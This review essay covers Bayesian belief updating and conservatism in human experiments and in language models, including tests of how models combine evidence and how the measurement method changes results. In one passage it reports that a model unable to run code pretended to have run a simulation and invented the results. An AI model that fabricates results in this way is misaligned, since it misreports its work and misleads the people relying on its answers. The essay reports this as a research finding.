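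Corner and colleagues simulated a participant rather than testing new ones. The simulated participant treats the experimenter as an unreliable witness who reports the colour of a randomly drawn chip correctly only 60% of the time. It was conservative, and as in Phillips and Edwards's 1966 experiments, its conservatism was greater when each chip was more informative and stayed about the same as the sample grew.

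The fit is weaker quantitatively, because the simulation's settings give nearly the same evidence weight for bags split 70 to 30 (0.19) and 60 to 40 (0.20). The constant weight is a bigger problem, because in Benjamin's pooled data the weight falls as evidence accumulates. Separate doubts about each draw cannot produce that fall.

When a participant doubts the whole session, the right evidence weight can fall as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30% chance that the experimenter staged every draw in a way that favours neither bag, and nothing in the draws makes staging seem more or less likely. The right answer is then a weighted average of the ordinary posterior and 50%. After one red chip it is 64%, for an evidence weight of 0.68. After eight red and four blue it is 83%, for a weight of 0.46. The answer never exceeds 85%, however many chips the participant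 sees. Corner and colleagues acknowledge that treating each draw as a separate report is arguably the wrong model when one person makes all the draws, but they argue that participants have no way to know how the experimenter might be cheating.

They also propose testing this by letting participants draw the chips themselves. If distrust of the experimenter causes conservatism, the error should disappear. If Winkler and Murphy are right that people carry over habits from everyday evidence, the error should largely remain, because chips are just as unfamiliar when participants draw them.

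### When the source itself can change

Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) studied a task in which the process producing the data can change partway through. Participants watched a series of red and blue balls that came from a mostly red source at first, but the source could switch to a mostly blue one. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the source had switched. They knew how likely a switch was and how different the two sources were.

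Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it, a bias they called system neglect. When the system is stable and the signals are noisy, an unexpected signal is probably due to chance, and people overreact to it. They underreact when the system is unstable and the signals are precise.

A single blue ball at the start can illustrate both errors. A stable system might have a 2% chance of a switch before each ball, with sources that are 60% and 40% red. After the blue ball, the probability that the switch has happened is only 3%. An unstable system might have a 20% chance of a switch, with sources that are 90% and 10% red, and the same ball should raise the probability to 69%. Someone who says 30% in both cases is far too high for the stable system and far too low for the unstable one, even though they responded to the blue ball in the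 same way.

Similarly, Augenblick and colleagues found that people overrated weak signals and underrated strong ones. In both cases, people adjust too little for features of the process that produces the data, even when they know them. An experimenter who tested only the unstable system would report under-reaction and could wrongly predict it for the stable system too.

### Does the argument explain base-rate neglect?

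Doubt about the evidence easily explains conservatism, but in the cab problem it would shift answers in the opposite direction from the error people make. The correct answer is 41%. Someone who distrusted the witness should stay closer to the base rate of 15%, yet the most common answer is 80%. To reach 80% by Bayes' rule from a 15% prior, a participant would have to believe that the witness is right about 96% of the time, despite being told 80%.

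Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, worked out which errors limited trust can produce. Their reasoner follows Bayes' rule but replaces each stated likelihood with a mixture:

perceived likelihood = trust × stated likelihood + (1 − trust) × alternative likelihood

The alternative is whatever other process the reasoner suspects produced the data. With a trust of 0.7 and an alternative that gives red half the time, this calculation turned 70% into 64% for the doubtful chips. Noor and Yang prove that updating is always conservative when the alternative reveals nothing about the truth.

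They also define an average form of base-rate neglect, in which unlikely claims tend to gain probability and likely claims tend to lose it. Leaving aside cases where a belief moves in the wrong direction, this happens only if the alternative process the reasoner suspects is *more* accurate than the stated one. "Distrust" is a strange name for this, since the reasoner suspects that the evidence is better than stated. One example is Birnbaum's argument that the witness deserves more credit than the test suggests.

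A participant could instead distrust the base rate. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the 15% figure is irrelevant to this accident, and that Blue and Green are equally likely if it is. Their prior then rises to 32.5% and their posterior to 66%. Such distrust is more plausible in the engineer–lawyer problem, where the base rate matters only if someone really drew the descriptions at random. Corner and colleagues note that participants neglected the base rate less when they made the draws themselves. But doubt about a base rate does not obviously explain why beliefs fell after a "draw" of no beads in Troutman and Shanteau's experiment.

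*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that the base-rate fallacy depends on problems in which some information is clearly the base rate and the rest is clearly about the individual case. Outside the laboratory, information may not divide this way, and the fallacy may then be undefined.

### Can the argument be refuted?

A researcher who may choose after the fact whether participants doubted the evidence, the base rate or neither can use the argument to excuse almost any answer. Winkler and Murphy come close to this at one point. They cite an experiment by Chinnis and Peterson that seemed to refute the idea that people are conservative because they are used to changing situations. They then discount it because the setting was artificial and its changes were very simple. That may be fair, but supporters of the argument cannot accept artificial experiments only when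 the results suit them.

Noor and Yang offer a better test. Recall the factory scanner that flags 80% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones, and compare it with one that flags 8% of faulty parts and 2% of sound ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 in both cases, so if half of all parts are faulty, a flagged part is faulty with probability 80% in both. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the scanner is broken and flags half of all parts regardless should answer differently:

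| Reasoner | Common flag (80% and 20%) | Rare flag (8% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the scanner | 80% | 80% |
| Evidence weight of 0.8 | 75% | 75% |
| Suspects a broken scanner | 77% | 64% |

A rare flag is a reason to suspect a fault, because a broken scanner would produce one much more often than a working one. In Grether's equation, only the likelihood ratio matters, so giving evidence a low weight would not produce a difference between the columns. The test can therefore distinguish doubt about the process from a general tendency to discount evidence, and it would be easy to run on a language model.

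Noor and Yang cite a similar experiment on people by Saeed (2026). Participants updated less on average when the signal was rarer, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio were held fixed. This is evidence that limited trust is at least part of the explanation.

Doubts about where evidence comes from can make an apparent error reasonable, but they can also cause errors, because people don't always handle them rationally. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) gave participants rival processes that could have produced the same data. A Bayesian would weigh every process by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Participants most often put all their weight on the process that fitted best. Those who weighed several processes often did so with a systematic bias, and participants frequently became more certain of a conclusion whatever the data showed.

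### When Bayes' rule makes a forecast worse

Another way to test the argument is to compare people's answers with what happened. Winkler and Murphy describe a 1972 experiment by Murphy, Snapper and Peterson in which experienced weather forecasters studied sets of nine charts from past days. In one procedure, the forecasters looked at all nine charts and gave a probability of rain or snow. In the other, they gave a likelihood ratio for each chart, and the researchers used Bayes' theorem to combine the ratios.

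The direct judgments moved less than the calculated probabilities, so they were conservative by the standard of the 1960s. But they also scored better against the weather that followed, which suggests that the calculated probabilities were too extreme. The calculation probably counted some information more than once, because all nine charts described the same weather. Domas and Peterson found a similar result in a laboratory task with dependent evidence. These results were a problem for the design of Edwards's computer programs, which combined people's likelihoods in the same way, partly on the assumption that less conservative answers were better.

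Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found something similar in language models. They compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account, and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian computation did. They conclude that the models' probabilities are misspecified, meaning that they describe the world incorrectly.

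Bayes' rule gives the best answer only if its inputs are right. Suppose a model starts from 50%, reads four news articles, and judges that each has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. But if all four articles repeat a single agency report, only one ratio should count, and the right answer is 75%. A model that reads the articles together and answers 80% is much closer to 75%, even though it ignored its own likelihood ratios.

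The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Over many cases like this one, the calculated 98.8% would score 0.244 and the rough 80% would score 0.190. Always saying 50% would score 0.250, so the exact calculation is only slightly more accurate than ignoring the articles.

Whether the model in this example updates too much or too little depends on the standard. Its answer of 80% implies an evidence weight of 0.32 relative to its own likelihoods, which looks like severe conservatism, but the evidence actually warranted a slightly smaller update. Atwell and colleagues' method relies on the model's own likelihoods, so applying it here would show under-updating. If a developer responded by training the model to follow its likelihoods more closely, its forecasts would get worse.

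A heuristic that updates less than Bayes' rule may lose its advantage on other tasks. The advantage could disappear if the articles were independent, or if the model learned to recognise copies and lowered its likelihood ratios accordingly. If a model's likelihood ratios were too close to 1, a heuristic that updated more than Bayes' rule would do better.

Winkler and Murphy suggested a way to find out, without knowing the true likelihoods, whether a forecaster updates too much or too little. A researcher takes the likelihood ratio implied by each change in the forecaster's probability, raises it to some power, and scores the adjusted forecasts against outcomes. A best-scoring power above 1 means the forecaster was updating too little, and one below 1 means too much. The best power would be about 0.8 for the model's 80% and 0.25 for the calculated 98.8%.

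## Model performance when every probability is supplied

In the chip and cab problems, doubts about the data-generating process made it hard to tell whether people's answers were wrong. Researchers testing language models can remove most of these doubts by stating every probability or by showing the model enough clean data to learn them. In the terms of the 1960s debate, such tests measure how well a model aggregates evidence and leave little room for the model to misperceive it. Some models still make large errors in both directions, but models with a reasoning mode make far fewer.

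### Invented proteins

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal built a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model must work out which of eight proteins is in a sample. They used a language model to invent names for the proteins, attributes and experiments, and chose the numbers at random, so no player can rely on facts learned in training. Each protein has its own average and spread for each attribute. The prompt includes all of these averages and spreads, along with a prior. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of an attribute. After each experiment, the model gives a probability for every protein and chooses the next experiment.

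In a small example, a sample is initially equally likely to be any of four proteins. An experiment then shows that its "Helix-Torsion Index" is −1.47. The index has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for the protein Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. Under normal distributions with these values, the reading is about 29 times more probable for Xylocorein than for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. The updated probabilities should therefore be 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

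Without reasoning mode, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gave the two possibilities 64.3% and 35.7%. It correctly identified the more likely one, but it treated a likelihood ratio of 29 as if it were 1.8, which corresponds to an evidence weight of about 0.17. With reasoning mode on, it gave exactly the correct figures.

Filbry and colleagues score answers by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each protein, they divide the correct probability by the model's probability and take the logarithm, then average the logarithms, weighting each by the protein's correct probability. The result is zero only when the two sets match, and in the example it is 0.32. The score is worst when a model almost rules out a protein that is still plausible. The researchers wanted this heavy penalty because a scientist who discards a true hypothesis too early may never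 return to it. However, KL divergence does not show the direction of an error, since a model that is too cautious can get the same score as one that is too sure.

Five open models, run without reasoning mode, played 40 games each and were compared with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly and chose its own experiments. By the end, every model gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than the program did. Some of this gap may come from worse choices of experiment rather than bad updating. The newer models often ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

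Three of the five models have a reasoning mode. With it on, their KL divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they ran, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut short by the limit on written reasoning. The models also generated thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) rechecking answers that were already right, which would take a lot of computation in an investigation with many updates.

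The researchers also used 20 Questions. The model tries to identify an animal and may ask any yes-or-no question, so nobody can list all the hypotheses or state the correct likelihoods in advance. The model supplies the likelihoods itself by estimating how probable each answer would be for each animal on its current list. As with Atwell and colleagues' method, the test shows only whether the model's posterior is consistent with its own likelihoods.

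Without reasoning mode, every model again ended more than 30 points behind the exact program, and the weakest almost never found the animal. Reasoning mode narrowed the gap for all three models that had it, and Gemma-4-31B's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Posteriors that no formula gives

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, a protein's attributes depend on one another, and experiments give noisy readings that depend on several attributes. The prompt still determines every probability, but to calculate how probable a reading is, a player must average over all possible attribute values, and no formula gives that average. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which averages the results of many randomly generated examples.

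Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning mode on. In one example, the model set up the problem correctly and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It couldn't run code, but it proceeded as if it had run the simulation and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it mostly used each attribute's average and ignored the spread, which led it to rule out two proteins that should together have received 42% of the probability. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million random examples for each protein.

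| Protein | Correct answer | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | Below 0.01 |

The answer with two zeros has the worst KL divergence even though its favourite is correct. (The calculation replaces each zero with one in a million, since otherwise the divergence would be infinite.)

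Across the full set of games, access to code brought Gemini close to the exact program in both its probabilities and its success. Gemma-4-31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation, so not every model invents simulation results when it lacks code. Gemini could be badly wrong or nearly exact on the same evidence depending on its tools, so a test without tools may be a poor guide to a deployed system that has them.

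### Coins and buttons

Models can also learn probabilities from examples. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that small open models assigned to "heads" as the next word when predicting a coin flip. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped. Models without training in following instructions generally still gave heads about 60 to 80%, whatever figure the prompt stated, and models with such training did only somewhat better. Examples worked better, with as few as three flips bringing the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, though some gap remained even after 100.

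Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and go wrong mainly because of poor priors. This is generous, because their measurements also show that some models quickly discount older evidence. They gave models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through, and estimated how fast older flips lost influence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each flip had 47% of the influence of the next one, so the latest three flips carried 90% of the total weight. Across eight models, the influence of each flip relative to the next ranged from 31% to 91%. Discounting older flips helps when a coin's bias can change, but a model that discounts them as quickly as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does would overreact to every flip of a coin whose bias is fixed.

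In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a game that separates the use of evidence from the search for it. Players see four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The game blocks up to three buttons on each round, so players cannot always press the one they want. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the 90% button. A red has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for the pressed button over any other, and a green has a ratio of 0.2, so one green cancels almost three reds from the same button.

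For each player, the researchers calculated how often a perfect Bayesian would have named the right button after seeing the same presses. A player who does worse than the Bayesian is using the evidence badly. If the Bayesian does worse than a near-optimal player would, the presses were poorly chosen.

Human participants succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of participants did about seven points better. Longer reasoning greatly improved how models used evidence but only slightly improved their choice of presses. Some reasoning models used evidence as well as people or better, but skilled people were clearly better at choosing what to press. Models with little or no reasoning did about equally well in short and long games, so they gained almost nothing from the extra evidence.

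Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how players carry evidence from one press to the next. Their equation multiplies the running log odds by a memory factor, then adds the new evidence. This factor is Grether's prior weight, with each posterior serving as the next prior. A factor below 1 gives early evidence too little weight, and a factor above 1 gives it too much. The best models had factors close to 1, while poor performers tended to be far above or below 1. In one game, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort kept favouring an early leader after the evidence had turned to another button, but at high effort it switched at the right time.

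### Poker hands

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found much larger errors in Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model without a reasoning mode. They compared 1,084 of its beliefs in two-player poker with two Bayesian calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the Bayesian figure was 66%, which Ilanyan and Jain call severe base-rate neglect.

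Its revisions were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct ones was only about 0.06. Being too responsive to evidence therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, since shrinking every revision would fix their average size but leave them almost unrelated to what the opponent did. Poker is a less pure test than ProteinWorld because the meaning of a bet depends on the opponent's strategy.

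### Forecasting a series of numbers

Different models have made different errors on forecasting tasks. Several groups borrowed an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues ran on people in 2023. A computer generates each value in a series by multiplying the previous one by a fixed number, the persistence, and adding a random shock. Participants see 40 values and then forecast future ones. If the persistence is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People forecast as if the persistence were higher than it is, especially when it is low, so they overreact to the latest value.

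Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed charts of such series to models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, overestimated the persistence, as people do. The large models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. Their one-step forecasts also became more biased when the prompt included the equation behind the series, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues had found that this information made no difference to people.

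Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found overreaction in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, using what economists call an error-revision regression. The model forecasts each value twice, first from two steps ahead and then from one. Suppose it first forecasts 10, raises this to 20 after seeing a new value, and the outcome is 15. The revision is +10 and the error, the outcome minus the final forecast, is −5. If a forecaster uses new information correctly, its revisions do not predict its errors. If outcomes tend to fall below the final forecast after upward revisions, it is revising too much. The coefficient measuring this relationship is zero for a rational forecaster, negative for one that overreacts and positive for one that underreacts.

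Qwen3-32B's coefficient was negative at all six levels of persistence, from −0.46 at persistence 0 to −0.26 at persistence 1. A coefficient of −0.46 means that when the model raises a forecast by 10, the new forecast is too high by 4.6 on average. However, erratic forecasts can look like overreaction here, as they can with Igoe and colleagues' slope.

The same model also overreacted to real data, on a measure that erratic forecasts would not distort in this way. Gao and colleagues gave it twelve monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Each extra percentage point in the latest return raised its forecast by 0.39 points, although real monthly returns tend to reverse slightly. The error on market data was therefore in the same direction as the error on the artificial series. This is a modest form of transfer, since the model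 had to continue a list of numbers in both tasks.

Telling Qwen3-32B that it was a "sophisticated rational investor" did not help in either task, and warning it about extrapolation reduced the error without removing it. Training it on correct forecasts removed the measured overreaction in the artificial series, where none of the new coefficients differed significantly from zero. For stocks, training on actual later returns changed the effect of the latest month from +0.39 to −0.12. Each task had separate training data, so these results do not show whether a correction learned on artificial series would carry over to stocks.

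*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated another human experiment, in which participants forecast demand for a product. It measured a forecaster's response, meaning the share of the latest surprise that the forecaster carries into the next forecast. If the forecast was 100 and demand was 120, a forecaster with a response of 0.5 would next forecast 110. The right response is 0 in the stable setting, where surprises are temporary, and 0.94 in the unstable setting, where most of each surprise lasts.

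| Forecaster | Response in stable setting | Response in unstable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

People and models both responded too much when demand was stable and too little when it was unstable, the same pattern as in Massey and Wu's experiments on changing sources. But the models responded less than people in both settings, so they were more accurate than people when demand was stable and less accurate when it was unstable.

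GPT-4 was nearly correct in Bini and colleagues' one-step forecasts but made only about a third of the right adjustment in Zhang and colleagues' unstable setting, which makes it hard to attribute a fixed tendency to the model. However, the studies differed in format as well as in the series, since one used charts and the other text.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Researchers can also test transfer by training a model to update well on an artificial task and then giving it a different one. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with flight recommendations in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later published in *Nature Communications*. A simulated traveller chooses among three flights that differ in price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The model recommends a flight, learns which one the traveller preferred, and tries again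 with new flights. Over five rounds, it should work out what the traveller cares about. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can calculate the exact posterior after every choice.

Most untrained models learned little after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help much, though none of them had a built-in reasoning mode.

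Qiu and colleagues then trained three open models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the flights travellers actually preferred. The table gives the share of correct recommendations for models including Google's Gemma 2 9B. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
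|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Training a model on the program's guesses worked better than training it on the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because copying a Bayesian's best guesses should teach a model to stay uncertain until it has evidence. Early in the game, the right answer depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed.

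The trained skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online, where it is difficult to build a full Bayesian model. This is direct evidence that a model can learn belief updating on a synthetic task and use it elsewhere. However, in all these tasks the model infers someone's tastes from their choices, while a forecaster reading the news or a scientist interpreting an experiment must use other kinds of evidence. Researchers also trained this skill deliberately, so the result does not show that an untrained model's errors carry over in the same way.

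Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the source of the improvement inside the trained Gemma models. The Bayesian-trained model, which learned from the program's guesses, agreed with the program's top choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The researchers used simple statistical tools called probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity. The Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the correct posterior.

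When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred those beliefs into the model trained on correct answers, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. Training on the program's guesses therefore seems to improve both what a model infers about the traveller and how it uses that inference. The Bayesian-trained model also made sensible mistakes. When it recommended the wrong flight, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%.

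### Which models can combine given numbers

Models with a reasoning mode can now combine stated probabilities correctly in most cases, provided that they have room to finish the calculation and can run code when no formula exists. Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, can do this, so the strongest current models should be able to as well.

The coin, poker and demand-forecasting errors came from models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off. They are relevant to products that use small models or turn reasoning off to save time and money, but are weak evidence about strong models that reason before answering. Qwen3-32B's overreaction is harder to dismiss, because the model had to estimate the persistence from 40 values instead of reading it in the prompt. Agents in real investigations face a harder version of this problem, since they must often work out the likelihoods themselves.

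## How the way of asking changes the measured update

The size of a measured update depends on how researchers measure a model's belief before and after the evidence. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, a percentage it writes, several weighted percentages, or a choice it makes. Each method can miss an update that another would detect, and some can record an update when the evidence has not changed.

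### Probabilities of the next words

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore measure how probable a phrase is without asking the model to state it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes this probability from a percentage that the model writes as text.

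Sohaib Imran and colleagues used token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They studied models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests. Such a model only continues text, so they gave it text to continue. In one category, the claims are names of novelists and the evidence is a remark about reading tastes. They took three measurements in separate runs:

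- **Prior:** how probable "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" are after "My favourite author is".
- **Likelihood:** how probable "social observers" is after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading", and after the same words with Shakespeare's name.
- **Posterior:** how probable each name is after "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is".

The test compares two names at a time because nobody could list every possible answer. The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio. The observed update is the log of the posterior ratio minus the log of the prior ratio. Suppose a model at first gives Austen half the probability of Shakespeare, and gives "social observers" three times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. By Bayes' rule, Austen should end up 1.5 times as probable as Shakespeare.

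Imran and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between expected and observed updates, over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding conversation. The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. The test included no model larger than 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to today's leading models.

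A model that made exactly half of every required update would still have a coefficient of 1, because the coefficient does not measure whether updates are the right size. The slope of observed against expected updates does, and it was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models whose slopes Imran and colleagues list. At 0.46, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B, a likelihood ratio of 3 has the effect of a ratio of 1.65. Austen's probability relative to Shakespeare's then rises from 0.5 to only 0.83, so Shakespeare remains more probable.

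Imran and colleagues write that the cause of this apparently severe conservatism is unclear. The slope was lower when the evidence phrase was less probable, so they suspect that it is low because their evidence phrases were far less probable than the names. The names were at most three tokens long, while some evidence phrases ran to more than twenty words. In a long phrase, incidental word choices have more chances to distort the likelihoods, and random error in the expected updates flattens a fitted slope even if the model updates correctly. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.74. If random error in the likelihoods caused all the scatter, the true slope would be about 0.84 instead of 0.46. Measurement error could therefore explain most, but not all, of the apparent under-updating in this model.

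Imran and colleagues also doubt whether token probabilities match the beliefs that matter for action. The probability a model assigns to "Jane Austen" is a forecast of how a text continues, so it would fall if the preceding text made "Austen" alone more natural, even if she were still the most likely favourite author.

### A single stated number

A simpler method is to ask the model for the probability of a claim, ask again in a new conversation that includes the evidence, and subtract the first answer from the second. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using stated probabilities with reasoning models: most leading ones do not give access to token probabilities, and token probabilities read before a model reasons may not match its final answer.

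Their experiment tested single judgments, not updates. One item states that there was an accident on the highway and asks how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 such items from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each item 30 times. People's ratings spread across the scale, but the models rarely gave answers near the middle, although this pattern was weaker in GPT-5. The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely outcomes but diverged from them in between. More reasoning effort did not significantly change the median answer on any of the 30 items the researchers checked. The models' avoidance of middle answers is almost the reverse of DuCharme's explanation for conservatism, which was that people avoid extreme answers.

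Extreme answers leave no room for some updates. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule exactly but rounds its answers to the nearest ten percent. It starts at 97% before rounding and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, either for or against the claim.

| | Before | After supporting evidence | After opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 97% | 99.2% | 89% |
| Reported | 100% | 100% | 90% |

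The true evidence weight is 1 in both directions, but the supporting evidence appears to have no effect, so a researcher would estimate its weight as 0. Any fall after the opposing evidence counts as over-updating, because under Bayes' rule no finite amount of evidence can move a belief from exactly 100%. To calculate a weight for the opposing evidence, the researcher must replace 100% with a slightly lower number. The fall to 90% implies a weight of 1.7 if that number is 99%, and 3.4 if it is 99.9%.

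Rounding also distorts updates in the middle of the scale. A rise from 61% to 64% disappears because both round to 60%, while a smaller rise from 64% to 66% is recorded as a rise from 60% to 70%.

Stated confidence can also lead to different conclusions from other measures of confidence in the same answers. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of evidence and measured confidence by a stated number, token probabilities, and how often repeated answers agreed. Evidence that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory slightly raised confidence as measured by token probabilities and agreement, but did not significantly change stated confidence. Evidence that contradicted the right answer significantly lowered confidence in only one case, GPT-4o's stated numbers. These models are old, but the choice of measure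 could affect results for newer ones in the same way. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between stated confidence and confidence measured in other ways, with stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how models update on everyday sentences, using the numbers the models stated. Each of the 240 test pairs had a photograph's caption as its premise and a hypothesis about the scene. Each pair came with two sentences written by people, one to make the hypothesis more likely and one to make it less likely. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and means of access. Two small models run locally answered for all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations answered for 120.

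The main measure, directional movement, is the average change in the expected direction. If a model moves from 60% to 80% after the strengthening sentence and from 60% to 30% after the weakening one, its directional movement is 25 points, the average of 20 and 30. The prior cancels out, since the result is half the distance between the two posteriors. All 15 configurations moved in the expected direction on average, by 16 to 29 points.

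Individual answers were less orderly. The small local models left their answers unchanged after 16% to 29% of sentences, and Jhang suggests that they may often have given the same round number before and after. Across all the configurations, 5% to 25% of answers moved the wrong way. Many of these reversals were small, and some were probably noise, since the local models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average when Jhang repeated the same question. The prior and posterior also came from separate conversations. Such probabilities may be less consistent with each other than those from a single conversation, a possibility that *From Prompts to Posteriors* allows for by testing the two cases separately.

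Jhang then changed only the introduction to each new sentence, from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". Directional movement fell by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations and showed no clear reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. Some reduction is reasonable, because the first wording implies that the sentence is true, while an unnamed speaker may be wrong.

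Hearsay also produced more movement in the wrong direction in the seven configurations for which Jhang reports this comparison, so discounting the speaker does not fully explain the results. In one item about college football players, Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when told that the players were all 10 years old. When told only that someone had said so, it raised the probability to 100%. Jhang suggests that "someone said" can imply doubt about the claim, or that the model may be responding to the fact that somebody made the remark rather than to its content.

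The materials record which way each sentence should move a belief but not how far, so Jhang does not call any of these movements too large or too small. A rise from 50% to 70% is correct if the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and nobody knows whether it does. Even to judge whether models change their beliefs more or less than people do, researchers would have to ask people the same questions before and after they read each sentence.

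### Five weighted estimates

To reduce extreme answers, Jhang also asked each model for five estimates of the probability, with weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average. Answers of at most 5% or at least 95% became less common in all 15 configurations. Their share fell from 30% to 4% for Qwen3-8B and from 24% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In some models, the evidence also had less effect with this format. Qwen3-8B's directional movement fell from 18.6 points to 10.7, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 20.0 to 6.3. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by only 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's showed no clear drop. A researcher who used this format to avoid ceiling effects could therefore conclude that a small model is insensitive to evidence when the format caused much of the insensitivity. But the correct movement is unknown, so the smaller updates might be more accurate. Jhang proposes testing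 the format on information that should not change an answer, such as an irrelevant number, to see whether the format reduces all responses or only unwarranted ones.

The measured update also depends on how the researcher summarises the five estimates. In one item, a woman is using a computer, and the new sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store. This should lower the probability of the hypothesis. Gemma 4 26B gave most weight to a low estimate, which fits a demonstration computer, but included higher estimates in case she had brought in her own laptop for repair.

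| Summary of the five estimates | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the most weight | 75% | 15% | −60 |
| Weighted average | 49.6% | 32.5% | −17.1 |
| Unweighted average | 20% | 37% | +17 |

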